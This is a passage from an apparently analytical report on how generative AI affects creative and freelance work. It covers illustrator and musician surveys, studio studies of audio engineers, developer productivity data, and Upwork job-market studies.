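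Among respondents who had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half put their loss over the past year at £2,500 or more, and almost a quarter put it at £10,000 or more. Nearly half lost less than £2,500, perhaps one or two commissions. The 46% of responding illustrators who had lost work to AI therefore range from those who missed a single job to those whose careers ended.

Asking whether people have *ever* lost work also affects the trend. If the same people answer each year, the share who say yes can only rise, even if AI takes no more work than before. Suppose 20% of the illustrators who haven't yet lost a job to AI lose their first one each year. The share would go from 20% to 36% to 49% over three years, even though the rate of first losses stayed the same.

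Differences between the samples could also explain some of the rise. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. The overall figure was 46%, which implies that about 42% of respondents belonged to such a group. If only 20% had, the overall figure would have been 41% at the same rates.

AI is also changing the work that illustrators still get. Some 62% of the illustrators surveyed had received AI-generated images in a brief or a mood board (a collage showing the look a client wants). Clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comics artists also lost some jobs to AI and got others redrawing its output. Redrawing is still paid work, but the client has already made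 many of the decisions that an illustrator used to charge for. Among the illustrators surveyed, 31% were under pressure to accept lower fees and 27% to work faster.

Jiang and colleagues asked visual artists about several kinds of harm from generative AI, and fewer reported harm when the question was more concrete. Ninety percent said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 75% said it had made their jobs or client base less secure, but only 54% said it had reduced their income, while 43% reported no effect. The Japanese survey shows the same pattern more strongly. Opportunities are hard to count, and people who dislike AI can easily blame it for a general feeling that things are getting worse. Artists have a much better idea of what they earned last year, even if they can only guess at the reasons.

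In their comments, some of the artists described clear losses, such as an art director being fired. Others described burdens that wouldn't count as lost work, such as having to record their whole drawing process to prove they hadn't used AI. But one illustrator and printmaker said the spread of AI images had brought in more customers and shown that people value handmade work more than one might expect.

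The joint report *Brave New World?*, which five British organisations published in January 2026, collects many of these findings. The five are the photographers' and illustrators' associations, the Society of Authors, the Independent Society of Musicians and the performers' union Equity. The report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, according to Creative Boom's article of the same name. But it compiles separate surveys from between 2023 and 2025, according to The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use*, so the creators didn't all answer the same questions. It also includes earlier AOP and AOI results, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The often-repeated figure of 80,000 is the number of creators the organisations represent, most of whom didn't answer any of the surveys.

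### Who chooses to answer

None of these surveys sampled workers at random. People chose whether to answer, and those who had lost work to AI had more reason to do so. This could account for much of the AOP's 58%.

Suppose that 900 of the AOP's 3,000 members (30%) have lost work to AI, and that 37.5% of those 900 answer the survey but only 12.5% of the other 2,100 do. The AOP would get 600 responses, which matches its real response rate of 20%. About 338 of the 600, or 56%, would report lost work, almost twice the true share. Getting more responses in the same way wouldn't correct this error, so even with 25,000 respondents, the Freelance League of Japan can rule out only errors due to chance.

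Surveys can also understate lost work. Photographers who lost most of their income may have left the profession, or stopped paying for membership, before the survey arrived, so a survey of working photographers would miss the worst cases. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but an invitation that mentions lost work probably attracts more people who have lost some.

The Association of Illustrators' survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, began by listing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of artists' work. It said the answers would support campaigning and talks with the government, and asked readers to share the survey. It also invited illustrators whom AI hadn't affected, but they had less to gain from spending ten minutes on the questions. Illustrators who wanted stricter laws also had a reason to overstate their losses. None of this appeared in headlines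 such as Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026).

Jiang and colleagues screened participants unusually carefully. Artists recruited through social media had to provide evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio, before they received a personal link to the survey. This kept out impostors but didn't make the sample representative of artists. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that describing the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong negative opinions. About two thirds of respondents identified as LGBTQ+, which also suggests that the survey spread through particular communities.

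### How people know that AI took the work

Even a perfect sample of illustrators couldn't report losses they didn't know about. Sometimes a client tells an illustrator that she used an image generator, or he sees an AI picture in a magazine that used to hire him, but more often the client stops calling without saying why.

Suppose an illustrator loses three regular clients in the same year. One says he now uses AI, another does too but doesn't say so, and the third has run out of money. The illustrator has lost two clients to AI but can be sure of only one, and if he is angry enough he may blame AI for all three. Undercounting and overcounting like this are both common in ordinary business, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

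The AOI warned in its report against blaming AI alone, because the economy was weak and creative budgets had been shrinking for years. Its survey supports this, since more illustrators had seen their income fall (over half) than had ever lost work to AI (46%), so some of those who earned less knew of no job they had lost to AI. One photographer in the AOP survey called their loss "hard to quantify fully" and then reported a fall in turnover of over 60% in a year, or between £50,000 and £100,000. That figure overstates the loss to AI unless every lost customer switched to AI.

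Losses in music production are even harder to trace. A picture may contain signs of AI, but few listeners could tell from a finished song whether an engineer or software mixed it, so a mixing engineer may never learn that a former client now uses an automatic service. The main music surveys have published results on fears, opinions and use, but no figure for work already lost. The better evidence about illustrators can't simply fill that gap, because image generators spread earlier and a client can judge a picture at a glance.

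Researchers can count jobs and payments instead of asking workers whether AI is to blame for lost work. A study of freelancers described in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* did this and found that both work and pay fell. Surveys, however, can reveal changes that don't affect the number of jobs. For example, 36% of illustrators had to copy or fix AI images.

### Revenue at risk by 2028

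Some of the most widely quoted losses are projections. The consultancy Goldmedia, which ran the GEMA and SACEM survey, also projected that AI could cut music creators' revenues by up to 27%. The cumulative loss for the two societies' members could reach about €2.7 billion by 2028, according to sixpeas. A similar study for Australia and New Zealand estimated that 23% of revenues would be at risk by 2028. CISAC, the international confederation of societies like GEMA and SACEM, has published a similar worldwide projection.

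These figures come from models, although they often appear beside survey results as if people had reported them. Music Business Worldwide's *Generative AI music market to be worth $3bn by 2028* describes Goldmedia's study as combining market analysis, interviews with experts and the survey of members. Goldmedia estimated the revenue gap from the two societies' internal data and the interviews, so the survey finding that 71% of members feared for creators' livelihoods is not evidence for the 27% estimate.

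The projection depends on how much AI music replaces human music and how fast the market grows. It also assumes that AI companies don't compensate creators. That was realistic in 2023, but companies such as Suno have since signed licences with some music companies. It is unclear whether much of the licensing money will reach songwriters. If it does, the gap will be smaller.

Because the model allows for a growing market, a gap of 27% doesn't necessarily mean that creators will earn 27% less than they do now. Suppose their revenue would have grown from €100 million to €130 million without AI. Taking 27% off leaves €95 million, 5% less than at the start. If revenue would have grown to €140 million, they would earn €102 million, slightly more than at the start, despite losing €38 million to AI.

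The average loss is modest too. SACEM and GEMA together have about 300,000 members, so €2.7 billion comes to around €9,000 each over the whole period. But royalties are very unevenly distributed, so a few successful songwriters and publishers would bear much of the loss, while most members would lose far less. The projection covers royalties, which engineers who charge a flat fee for each mix or master don't receive. They would lose money only if artists and labels spent less on recording because their royalties fell, or used the same AI instead of hiring them.

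## How AI tools change what creative professionals do

AI tools can change an engineer's job even if the engineer keeps every client. Researchers have studied which tasks creative professionals hand over to software and which they keep by interviewing them, watching them in the studio and, for programmers, counting what they produce. The studio research is detailed but covers very few people.

### One button or full control

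To study mixing, Vanka and colleagues interviewed five professional engineers from their own contacts, sent a questionnaire to 22 professionals and pro-ams, and read six online discussions with about 30 participants, whom they took to be amateurs or pro-ams.

People wanted different things from the software depending on why they were mixing. The amateurs were mostly musicians who found mixing tedious and just wanted to release their songs, and one asked for a button that would do most of the work. Pro-ams used AI as a starting point and a way to learn, but wanted to change the result. Professionals wanted the most control, and liked software that made suggestions they could adjust. One said an engineer might think of five amazing ideas for a mix, while software could offer a hundred to choose from.

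The questionnaire asked whether the 22 engineers would want to use four kinds of tool:

| Tool | Yes | No | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging and labelling tracks | 55% (12 people) | 31% (7) | 14% (3) |
| Automatic mastering | 45% (10) | 36% (8) | 19% (4) |
| Automatic mixing | 27% (6) | 50% (11) | 23% (5) |
| Automatic effects on single tracks | 23% (5) | 64% (14) | 13% (3) |

Vanka and colleagues concluded that engineers accept automatic mixing more readily than automatic effects, but only one more person said yes to mixing than to effects. The difference in acceptance between labelling and mixing is more convincing, and it fits the engineers' comments.

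The 45% for mastering doesn't necessarily mean less work for mastering engineers, because many of the professionals used automatic mastering only to make a draft louder before sending it to the client, which nobody was paying a mastering engineer to do. Twelve of the 22 didn't use AI in their mixing.

### Speed in the studio

More recent research suggests that professionals will give up some control to save time. In *It's All About Speed*, McClellan and Morreale (2025) studied five professionals in New Zealand who work as both producers and engineers. They watched three work on a track for about two hours each and interviewed the other two by video.

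All five participants used Soothe2, a program that finds harsh resonances in a recording and turns them down. One said it achieved results he couldn't get by hand. Some also used The God Particle, which processes a whole mix and shows very little of what it is doing. One participant liked it because it was easy, but he wouldn't have used it without first watching its designer explain how he uses it. Another said she couldn't trust it and wished she could at least see inside. McClellan and Morreale had expected professionals to care more about seeing what a tool is doing.

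These engineers could still hear a bad result and switch the software off. One, working in an unfamiliar room, used an automatic mastering program only to check whether his mix had too much bass, then corrected the problem himself.

Professionals hurry partly for financial reasons, because on a flat fee they earn more per hour if they finish sooner. One participant expected to do less work on each song and charge lower rates, but thought he might complete more songs. He could maintain his income this way only if clients ordered enough songs, as the mixing arithmetic showed.

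Another participant mentioned star mixers who have three or four assistants and finish about 300 songs a year. These mixers probably already spend much of their time directing and checking work. Software could let an ordinary engineer work in a similar way without hiring anyone, which would help the engineer but leave less work for assistants. The participant who expected lower rates also predicted that automation would "chop off the bottom of the industry", meaning the assistants. Forte, software released since the interviews, automates the preparation of a mixing session.

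Beginners might learn some of the trade from software instead of from working as an assistant to an engineer. Koo and colleagues suggest using their mixing system, MixAgent, to teach engineers, which seems reasonable because users can inspect every setting it chose. But an engineer's assistant also meets artists and builds a reputation, which is harder to do alone with a program.

Sound designers, who create the sounds for films and games, are more divided about AI. *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences* (Garcia and Reiss, 2026) surveyed 76 audio practitioners in 21 countries and interviewed 20 of them, including seven music producers. In the survey, 34% were willing to adopt AI tools, 38% were undecided and 26% were opposed. Participants preferred software with adjustable controls to software that generates a sound from a typed description.

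The interviewees accepted generated sounds for low-budget work such as social media clips, where the designer's job was shifting to choosing among them. For more expensive work, such as films and high-end games, they still expected to make the sounds themselves. One example was the soundscape of 1920s Mexico, which needs historical detail that a generator trained on general recordings is unlikely to get right.

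Several of the 76 participants feared that sound design would become a niche craft, open only to people who had learned it before AI took over the entry-level tasks. This is plausible, but it is mostly experienced people's view of what beginners need, since only 12 participants described themselves as beginners.

### What people report and what the logs record

In interviews with 125 creative professionals who use AI, 97% said it saved them time and 68% said it had improved their work (Anthropic, 2025). Nearly half were writers and a fifth were visual artists, with only a few musicians. Anthropic's model Claude conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each and were part of a study of 1,250 professionals. One photographer had cut the time it took to deliver edited pictures from 12 weeks to about three, and spent some of the time saved on edits there had been no time for before.

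The 97% figure probably overstates how many creative workers benefit from AI. Anthropic recruited people through websites that offer paid online tasks, and people who avoid AI are unlikely to volunteer to be interviewed by it.

However, some people may hide their use of AI because others disapprove of it. Of the 125, 70% mentioned trying to manage how their peers judged them for using it. A reporter for the Nashville radio station WPLN kept hearing that songwriters were using AI to alter the voices on their demos, but couldn't find anyone who would discuss it on the record. Yet the head of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, has testified that he sees AI in every studio.

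All 125 participants said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but several admitted they didn't always manage it. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that a plug-in had most of the control. Surveys that find creative workers insist on control may therefore reflect their preferences more than how they actually work.

Anthropic partly checked such accounts for the general workforce by comparing interviews with its records of how people use Claude. Among the 1,000 interviewees from all kinds of occupations, 65% said AI mainly assisted them and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In the usage records, however, AI assisted with 47% of tasks and did 49% outright.

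Workers may be overstating how much they contribute, but Anthropic lists other possible reasons for the gap. The interviewees weren't the same people as the users in the records, they may use other companies' AI for other tasks, and they may rewrite what Claude produces after the conversation ends.

The two figures also count different things, people in one case and tasks in the other. Suppose that 65 of 100 workers use AI mainly as an assistant, and it assists with 60% of the tasks they bring to it. For the other 35 workers, it assists with only 23%. If everyone brings it equally many tasks, AI assists with 47% of the total, even though all 100 workers have described themselves correctly. The gap is a reason to treat "it only assists me" with some caution, but it doesn't show that people are wrong about how they use AI.

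Both figures describe people who use AI, which is a more serious problem for the claim that AI only shifts roles. One creative director told Anthropic that a product photographer who used to cost $2,000 a day no longer gets the work, and added, "my gain is another creative's loss." A study that followed only the director would record a role shift, because the director now gets product images in a new way, but it would miss the photographer's displacement. Interviews with people who use AI can show that tasks are moving, but they usually leave out the people who used to do those tasks.

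### Who gets the new tasks

In Nashville, the losses are easier to trace because songwriters have long paid other people to record their demos. Woodbridge and O'Hare write that working musicians make less direct use of song generators than of software for mixing and repairing recordings. That no longer seems true for demos in Nashville, where one songwriter called AI "ubiquitous", from beginners to the top writers, according to Futurism's summary of reporting by The Verge.

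The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to the Ozempic of the music industry* describes a songwriter whom a star asked for new material. She gave her lyrics and chords to an AI and sent back a polished demo almost at once, and the star wanted to record it. Session musicians who used to play on demos are getting fewer jobs, and so are studio assistants. The songwriter now directs the recording and chooses the best version, work a producer might have done before.

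A songwriter's first-person account in RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026) shows how much work this can involve. The songwriter generated many versions of a song in Suno, kept two, downloaded their separate instrumental tracks and combined the best parts at home. Not long ago, a recording that polished would have cost thousands of dollars and taken a couple of days with a producer, musicians and engineers. But the songwriter might never have paid for one, in which case the studio lost nothing. (The AI also sang the song better than the songwriter could.)

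Sometimes the new tasks are paid. Chrishonna Greene, a therapist and dating coach, made a theme song for her podcast in Suno and then asked the Ohio musician Eriq Troi to record his own version in the studio, according to WYSU (2026). Troi gained a job through Suno if Greene would otherwise have bought a stock tune, but he lost the composing work if she would otherwise have commissioned the whole theme from him.

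The new work can also be less creative than the old. In *Suno Demos*, Lefsetz (2026) recounts a story from the Nashville musician Kenny Greenberg about a country star who wanted the sound of one instrument on a Suno-generated demo copied exactly. The musicians still got paid, but for imitating a sound AI had generated, like the illustrators whose clients ask them to redraw AI images.

### Correcting the machine for less money

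Freelancers who correct AI's work may also earn less and learn less. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes a client who generates an article, notices that it sounds artificial, and hires a writer to fix it for less than an original article would have cost. The writer then spends her time removing errors instead of practising her own writing. When AI's articles no longer need correcting, she loses that work too, and by then her old skills have faded.

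As machine translation improved, many translators moved from writing translations to correcting a machine's drafts. This work pays less than translating from scratch, even though finding the mistakes in a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than writing a new translation.

Rajpal's article is a position paper, and its account of freelancers draws on interviews from an unfinished study. Its claim about fading skills is the least certain part, because an editor can learn a lot from bad writing by other people, and perhaps by AI.

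The claim about pay conflicts with Autor and Thompson's theory that wages rise when automation removes the easy part of a job, since correcting an AI draft seems to be the hard part. Rajpal answers that clients see correction as easy work that almost anyone can do, and pay accordingly. Both could be right for different clients. Clients who can tell a careful correction from a careless one have a reason to pay for careful work, but many clients can't tell the difference.

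*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) reports on interviews conducted between May and August 2025 with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, who worked mainly in design, software and marketing. Twenty-one used generative AI, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work, including 13 who used it themselves. Eleven of those 16 thought it was replacing other people, such as beginners, or work they didn't do themselves, such as simple logos or jobs in another sector.

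Hasan calls freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer has to use AI to keep up, but when everyone uses it, the price of the work falls. Suppose a logo takes five hours and sells for $50, so a designer earns $10 an hour. The first designer to make one in an hour with AI earns $50 an hour. Once all her competitors can do the same, the price might fall to $10. She would then be back to $10 an hour and need five times as many customers to fill her week. If she went back to working by hand, she would earn only $2 an hour.

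One group of freelancers in the study had an unwritten rule never to design a logo for less than $5, but the going rate fell to between $1 and $3. The man who described this blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and websites with ready-made templates. Another freelancer's client offered less, saying he could do the job with AI too.

These stories make the bind believable, but they don't show how common it is. Of the 30 people, 25 were students, only three described pressure on prices, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they earned per job.

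Experienced freelancers may suffer less. According to one developer, clients often build 60–70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need someone fairly senior to finish it. That fits Autor and Thompson's theory better than Rajpal's. This work is little help to beginners, who used to get the easier part.

### Adobe's case for redistribution

*How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), by Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, argues that AI is changing how creative work is divided rather than replacing creative workers. According to Adobe, AI now does more of the early brainstorming and late finishing, while people spend more of their effort on choosing, directing and dealing with clients.

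Adobe's headline figure, an 8% rise in US job advertisements for creative professionals, isn't evidence of growth because the two counts come from different sources. Adobe counted about 10,500 advertisements in September 2025 on the websites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and about 11,300 in April 2026 using data from the company Revelio Labs. It changed sources because Indeed had changed its policy. Two collections of advertisements can easily differ by 8% even if employers are hiring exactly as before. The reported increase in the share of advertisements that ask for AI skills, from 10% to 15%, has the same problem.

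In Adobe's survey of creative workers, 58% of US photography professionals made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting objects from pictures, but only 8% used it in setting up cameras and lights. Across all the creative professions, 24% used it in reviews with collaborators. These figures support the idea that AI does some tasks much more than others. They don't show that people now spend more time on the other tasks, because Adobe acknowledges that it didn't measure how people spend their time.

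Adobe also has a strong interest in the answer, since it sells subscriptions and AI features to creative workers and would like them to keep their jobs and welcome AI. The findings that suit Adobe less are therefore more persuasive. Of the US professionals, 46% were likely to call AI a threat to their profession. Several respondents were getting less social media work because clients now made it themselves and were satisfied with merely acceptable results.

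Some clients protect creative workers by restricting AI. One art director could use it for sketches and mock-ups but not to generate people in final advertisements. Another worked for a company that allowed AI in final work if the model was ethically trained and didn't infringe copyright. If a client bans AI mainly because of legal worries, models trained on licensed work could remove much of this protection.

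### Programmers as reviewers

Software engineers are further along in this shift than creative professionals, and companies keep detailed records of their work. Programmers submit most changes as pull requests, proposed edits that a colleague checks before they go into the product. As AI writes more of the code, a programmer's job becomes more about telling it what to do and reviewing the result.

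*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. In April 2026, the average developer submitted 44.3 pull requests (proposed code changes), 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

He et al. attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to AI, using a difference-in-differences analysis that compared developers with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. The rest of the increase came from a simultaneous rise among all developers, which AI may also have contributed to.

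By the end, the company was attributing about 90% of pull requests to AI, and it had automated much of the checking as well, although people often expect humans to move from making things to checking them. Software reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer faced twice as many pull requests as before, but the typical reviewer still wrote comments on only about three a month.

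Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, although that measure would miss problems that take longer to appear.

Managers' output rose the most when they started using AI, by 86% compared with 27% for ordinary developers, probably because managers who had written little code could now contribute. As with the creative director who stopped hiring a photographer, AI lets people who used to direct the work do some of it themselves.

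AI tools have increased the amount of code programmers write much more than the amount of software they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. With all generations of tools combined, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions. More new apps appeared in most of the app stores examined, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

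Demirer and colleagues explain the drop-off by weak links, as in O-ring jobs, because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one AI stage and one human stage of equal weight, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

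where A is what the AI produces and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Tripling A raises Y by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI output would raise it by just 26%, unless people also did more or AI took over part of the human stage.

### Whether audio work will follow

AI can already operate an engineer's software. *TOMORI* (Wang and Li, 2026) presents a system in which a language model inspects a project in REAPER, a popular digital audio workstation, and writes code to edit it. The engineer gets back a normal project that she can change.

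Wang and Li tested a system that uses language models to edit sound. They gave it 110 edits, each requested in three ways, from exact instructions to descriptions of the intended sound. The three main language models mostly made the right edits when the instructions were explicit, but did noticeably worse when the requests were abstract. In 28 of the abstract cases, the system also measured the sound, but that brought no clear improvement.

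If audio work develops as programming has, an engineer's first new task will be to translate musicians' requests into technical instructions for the software. For example, a singer might say that the vocal should feel closer. The engineer would work out that it needs less echo and a small boost in the upper frequencies, and the software would make those changes in every chorus. This would be a real change in the engineer's role, and a welcome one for engineers who dislike repetitive editing, but it would last only until the software got better at interpreting the singer's requests.

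The weak-link result suggests that faster mixing alone won't produce many more records. A singer who gets her mix back in an hour still has to write the next song, rehearse it and decide it's good enough to release. Engineers who earn less per song may therefore struggle to make up the difference by mixing more songs. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields, and music could differ because song generators can speed up the writing too.

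Software developers and audio engineers also differ in how they are paid. The developers in He et al.'s study worked at a single company, where a faster employee doesn't automatically earn less per code change. A freelance audio engineer who charges per song is closer to Hasan's logo designers, whose prices can fall as soon as clients believe the work has become easy.

The biggest difference between software and music may be who can check the work. Most clients can't read code, so a company that sells software needs a person or program to find its security holes before criminals do. A singer can check a mix by listening to it. She will miss some faults that an engineer would catch, but if her listeners don't notice them either, she has little reason to pay for the engineer's opinion.

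## Freelance platforms and online art sites after generative AI

Freelance websites publicly show the jobs clients advertise and the work freelancers have done, whereas there is no public record when a singer decides she no longer needs an engineer. Within months of ChatGPT's release, economists were using the websites' records to look for lost work.

### Short contracts and dated launches

Clients can cut back on freelance work faster than employers can cut staff. A shop owner who buys product descriptions in batches can stop within a week once ChatGPT can write them. An agency that employs a copywriter can't easily cut her hours by a fifth, because she also goes to meetings and answers clients' emails, and dismissing her is slow. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, chose the freelance site Upwork partly for this reason.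 Upwork also shows freelancers' rates, ratings and job histories, so researchers can collect records for tens of thousands of people.

The launch dates of AI tools also help researchers identify the tools' effects on freelance work. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Midjourney followed in July, and ChatGPT came out on November 30. If writers' work drops just after ChatGPT's release and other freelancers' work doesn't, ChatGPT is the most likely cause.

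Most employees do a mixture of tasks that an employer can't buy separately, so freelancers' losses on Upwork probably overstate what happens to employees in the short run. Those losses are a better guide to the prospects of a mixing engineer who charges by the song.

### Why one estimate is 2% and another 30%

In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui and colleagues summarise their study of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, proofreaders and copy-editors with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less, such as those in administrative services, video editing and data entry. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group.

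The researchers then repeated the analysis for image generators, with designers, image editors and artists as the affected group. They excluded writers so that ChatGPT's effect on them wouldn't distort the comparison. Jobs fell by 2.1% and earnings by 5.2%. These results are almost identical to those for ChatGPT, despite the different workers and launch dates, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

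Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found much larger losses. They analysed 1.4 million job posts on a large freelance site from July 2021 to July 2023. Their comparison group was "manual-intensive" work, which includes audio and video editing. Relative to this group, after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing fell by 30% and posts for software and web development by 21%, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after the image generators arrived.

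Part of the gap between 2% and 30% comes from what the researchers counted. Some job posts never lead to a hire. If the clients who stopped posting were mostly undecided about hiring, freelancers lost fewer jobs than posts.

Hui and colleagues also measured jobs per freelancer, which can understate the fall in total jobs when freelancers leave. Suppose 2,000 writers share 1,000 jobs a month. If the number of jobs falls by 20% and 300 writers close their accounts, the remaining 1,700 share 800 jobs. Each then averages 0.47 jobs a month instead of 0.5, a fall of only 6%. Hui and colleagues could see only the profiles that were still active in April 2023, so their averages leave out anyone who had given up by then.

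The 2% figure is probably also too low because of how it was calculated. Freelancers in the study started a job only once every two to three months on average, so most monthly counts were zero. Economists often use logarithms to estimate percentage changes, but zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a similar function that can handle zeros, the inverse hyperbolic sine. On this scale, going from no jobs to one is a rise of 0.88, so a fall of 0.02 means about 0.023 fewer jobs a month. For someone who averages 0.4 jobs a month, that is a loss of about 6%. They also found that a writer's chance of getting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level, which suggests a larger effect too.

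The comparison groups probably explain some of the remaining difference. Hui and colleagues compared writers with a broad group of other freelancers, which probably included programmers. If programmers were losing work to ChatGPT too, as Demirci and colleagues found, the writers' losses would look smaller than they were. Hui and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their estimate as a lower bound.

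*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that the monthly value of transactions in exposed parts of a freelance market was about $2,030, or 31.5% less than the roughly $2,964 it would have been without generative AI. Demand fell quickly while most freelancers stayed, so competition increased. Demirci and colleagues also found more competition, with applications per post rising by almost 9% in the affected kinds of work.

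### Relative losses in a growing market

Demand for a type of work can fall by 30% relative to other work without 30% of it disappearing, as Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) show in *Winners and losers of generative AI*. They sorted more than three million job posts into 116 groups by the skills clients asked for. They called a group substitutable if a non-expert using ChatGPT, as it was at launch, could do the work about as well as an expert. A group was complementary if the work still needed an expert but ChatGPT could at least halve the expert's time. They classed the rest as unaffected.

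After the launch, posts in the substitutable groups fell by 24% relative to the unaffected groups. But posts in the unaffected groups grew by 17%, so the substitutable groups shrank by about 11% in absolute terms (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues give this fall as 7% because they add the two percentages when they should compound them. By either figure, much of the relative loss for writers and translators came from growth in the unaffected groups.

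The same distinction may explain why reports about designers seem to conflict. A 2024 analysis covered by Entrepreneur found that freelance posts for graphic design rose, while those for video editing and production rose by 39%. Design posts can increase and still fall behind those for video editing, which is part of Demirci and colleagues' comparison group.

Teutloff and colleagues found that jobs of three weeks or less drove the fall in substitutable work. Posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59% relative to unaffected work, property descriptions and other real estate writing by 52%, and blog posts by 20%. Translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Fiction writing, editing, and scripts for explainer videos did not fall significantly. (With so many groups, some of the individual figures will be too high or too low by chance.)

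Beginners also lost work that ChatGPT couldn't do alone. In the complementary groups, job posts that asked for a novice fell by about 15% relative to unaffected work, while posts for more experienced people hardly changed. Only 8% of posts in these groups asked for novices, so the number of lost jobs was fairly small, but a freelancer with no ratings depends on jobs like these to get started.

### Whether a good reputation helps

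A strong reputation may not protect a mixing engineer from losing work to AI. Hui and colleagues found that past earnings, ratings and experience did not protect freelance writers and designers, and the best ones may have lost more than the rest. The INFORMS press release states that top performers were hit hardest, but the paper calls the evidence "suggestive", and many of the individual estimates are consistent with no difference between top performers and other freelancers.

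Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, contracts for translation, the most exposed work, fell by 7% relative to unexposed work. The loss was 9.6% in the last year of the data, so it was still growing more than three years after the launch. These figures may be too low because the data leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026, and AI may also have reduced work in the comparison group.

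Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong credentials, ratings and profiles got many more contracts than those with weak ones. In the work most exposed to AI, this advantage shrank by 6.2% relative to unexposed work, and by 10.3% in the last year. A simple explanation is that clients have less reason to pay for an excellent writer when AI helps a mediocre one produce decent copy.

However, Siddiq and Zhang's own check makes this result much less certain. They randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 categories of work 2,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. The estimated change was at least as large as the original in 35% of the shuffles, or 17% for the last year. The evidence is stronger when price is included. In the last year, demand in exposed work also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, and only 0.5% of the shuffles produced both changes at their original size or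 larger. There is good evidence that clients of exposed freelancers have become more interested in price, but we still don't know whether the best freelancers lose the most.

### More contracts for less money each

The most recent figures come from Upwork's own *Future Workforce Index* (2026), which reported that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Together, these imply that clients' total spending on such work rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65).

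This doesn't mean that creative freelancers earned 65% more. If a designer starts using an image generator for her regular clients, her contracts may move into the AI category and count as growth there, even though she has no new work. The fall in earnings per contract could mean that clients are paying less for the same job or that they are ordering smaller jobs. Upwork suggests that simple AI work may become less lucrative as more of it is done.

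A year earlier, Upwork's research director had said that graphic designers who used AI image or video tools were earning a premium, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). Both statements could be true if the premium shrank as other designers adopted the tools, as in the earlier example of the $50 logo.

Upwork earns money from both clients and freelancers, so it benefits if people believe AI creates freelance work. In its announcement, it encourages freelancers to become "AI Orchestrators" and emphasises that more complex AI work pays better. It has much less reason to exaggerate the 13% fall.

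Researchers from OpenAI and Upwork also compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do. Both companies have an interest in AI and freelancing going well together, but *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows what happened to four kinds of creative work over the following year.

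| Kind of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% | 14.5% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% | 5.9% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% | 2.3% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% | 1.0% |

The more people used ChatGPT for a kind of work, the more its share of freelance posts fell, as we would expect if clients were using it instead of hiring freelancers. Illustration did worse than graphic design, although image generators can help with both. A client who wants one picture can often use what the generator produces, but a brochure may need a designer to fit pictures, text and a company's branding together.

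The pattern held for 43 of the 63 kinds of work that Chin and colleagues compared between early 2023 and late 2025. These either lost share where ChatGPT use was relatively high or gained share where it was low. The other 20 didn't fit, so ChatGPT is clearly not the only thing that affects what clients order. Because the figures are shares, a kind of work can keep its share while the number of jobs falls.

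### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

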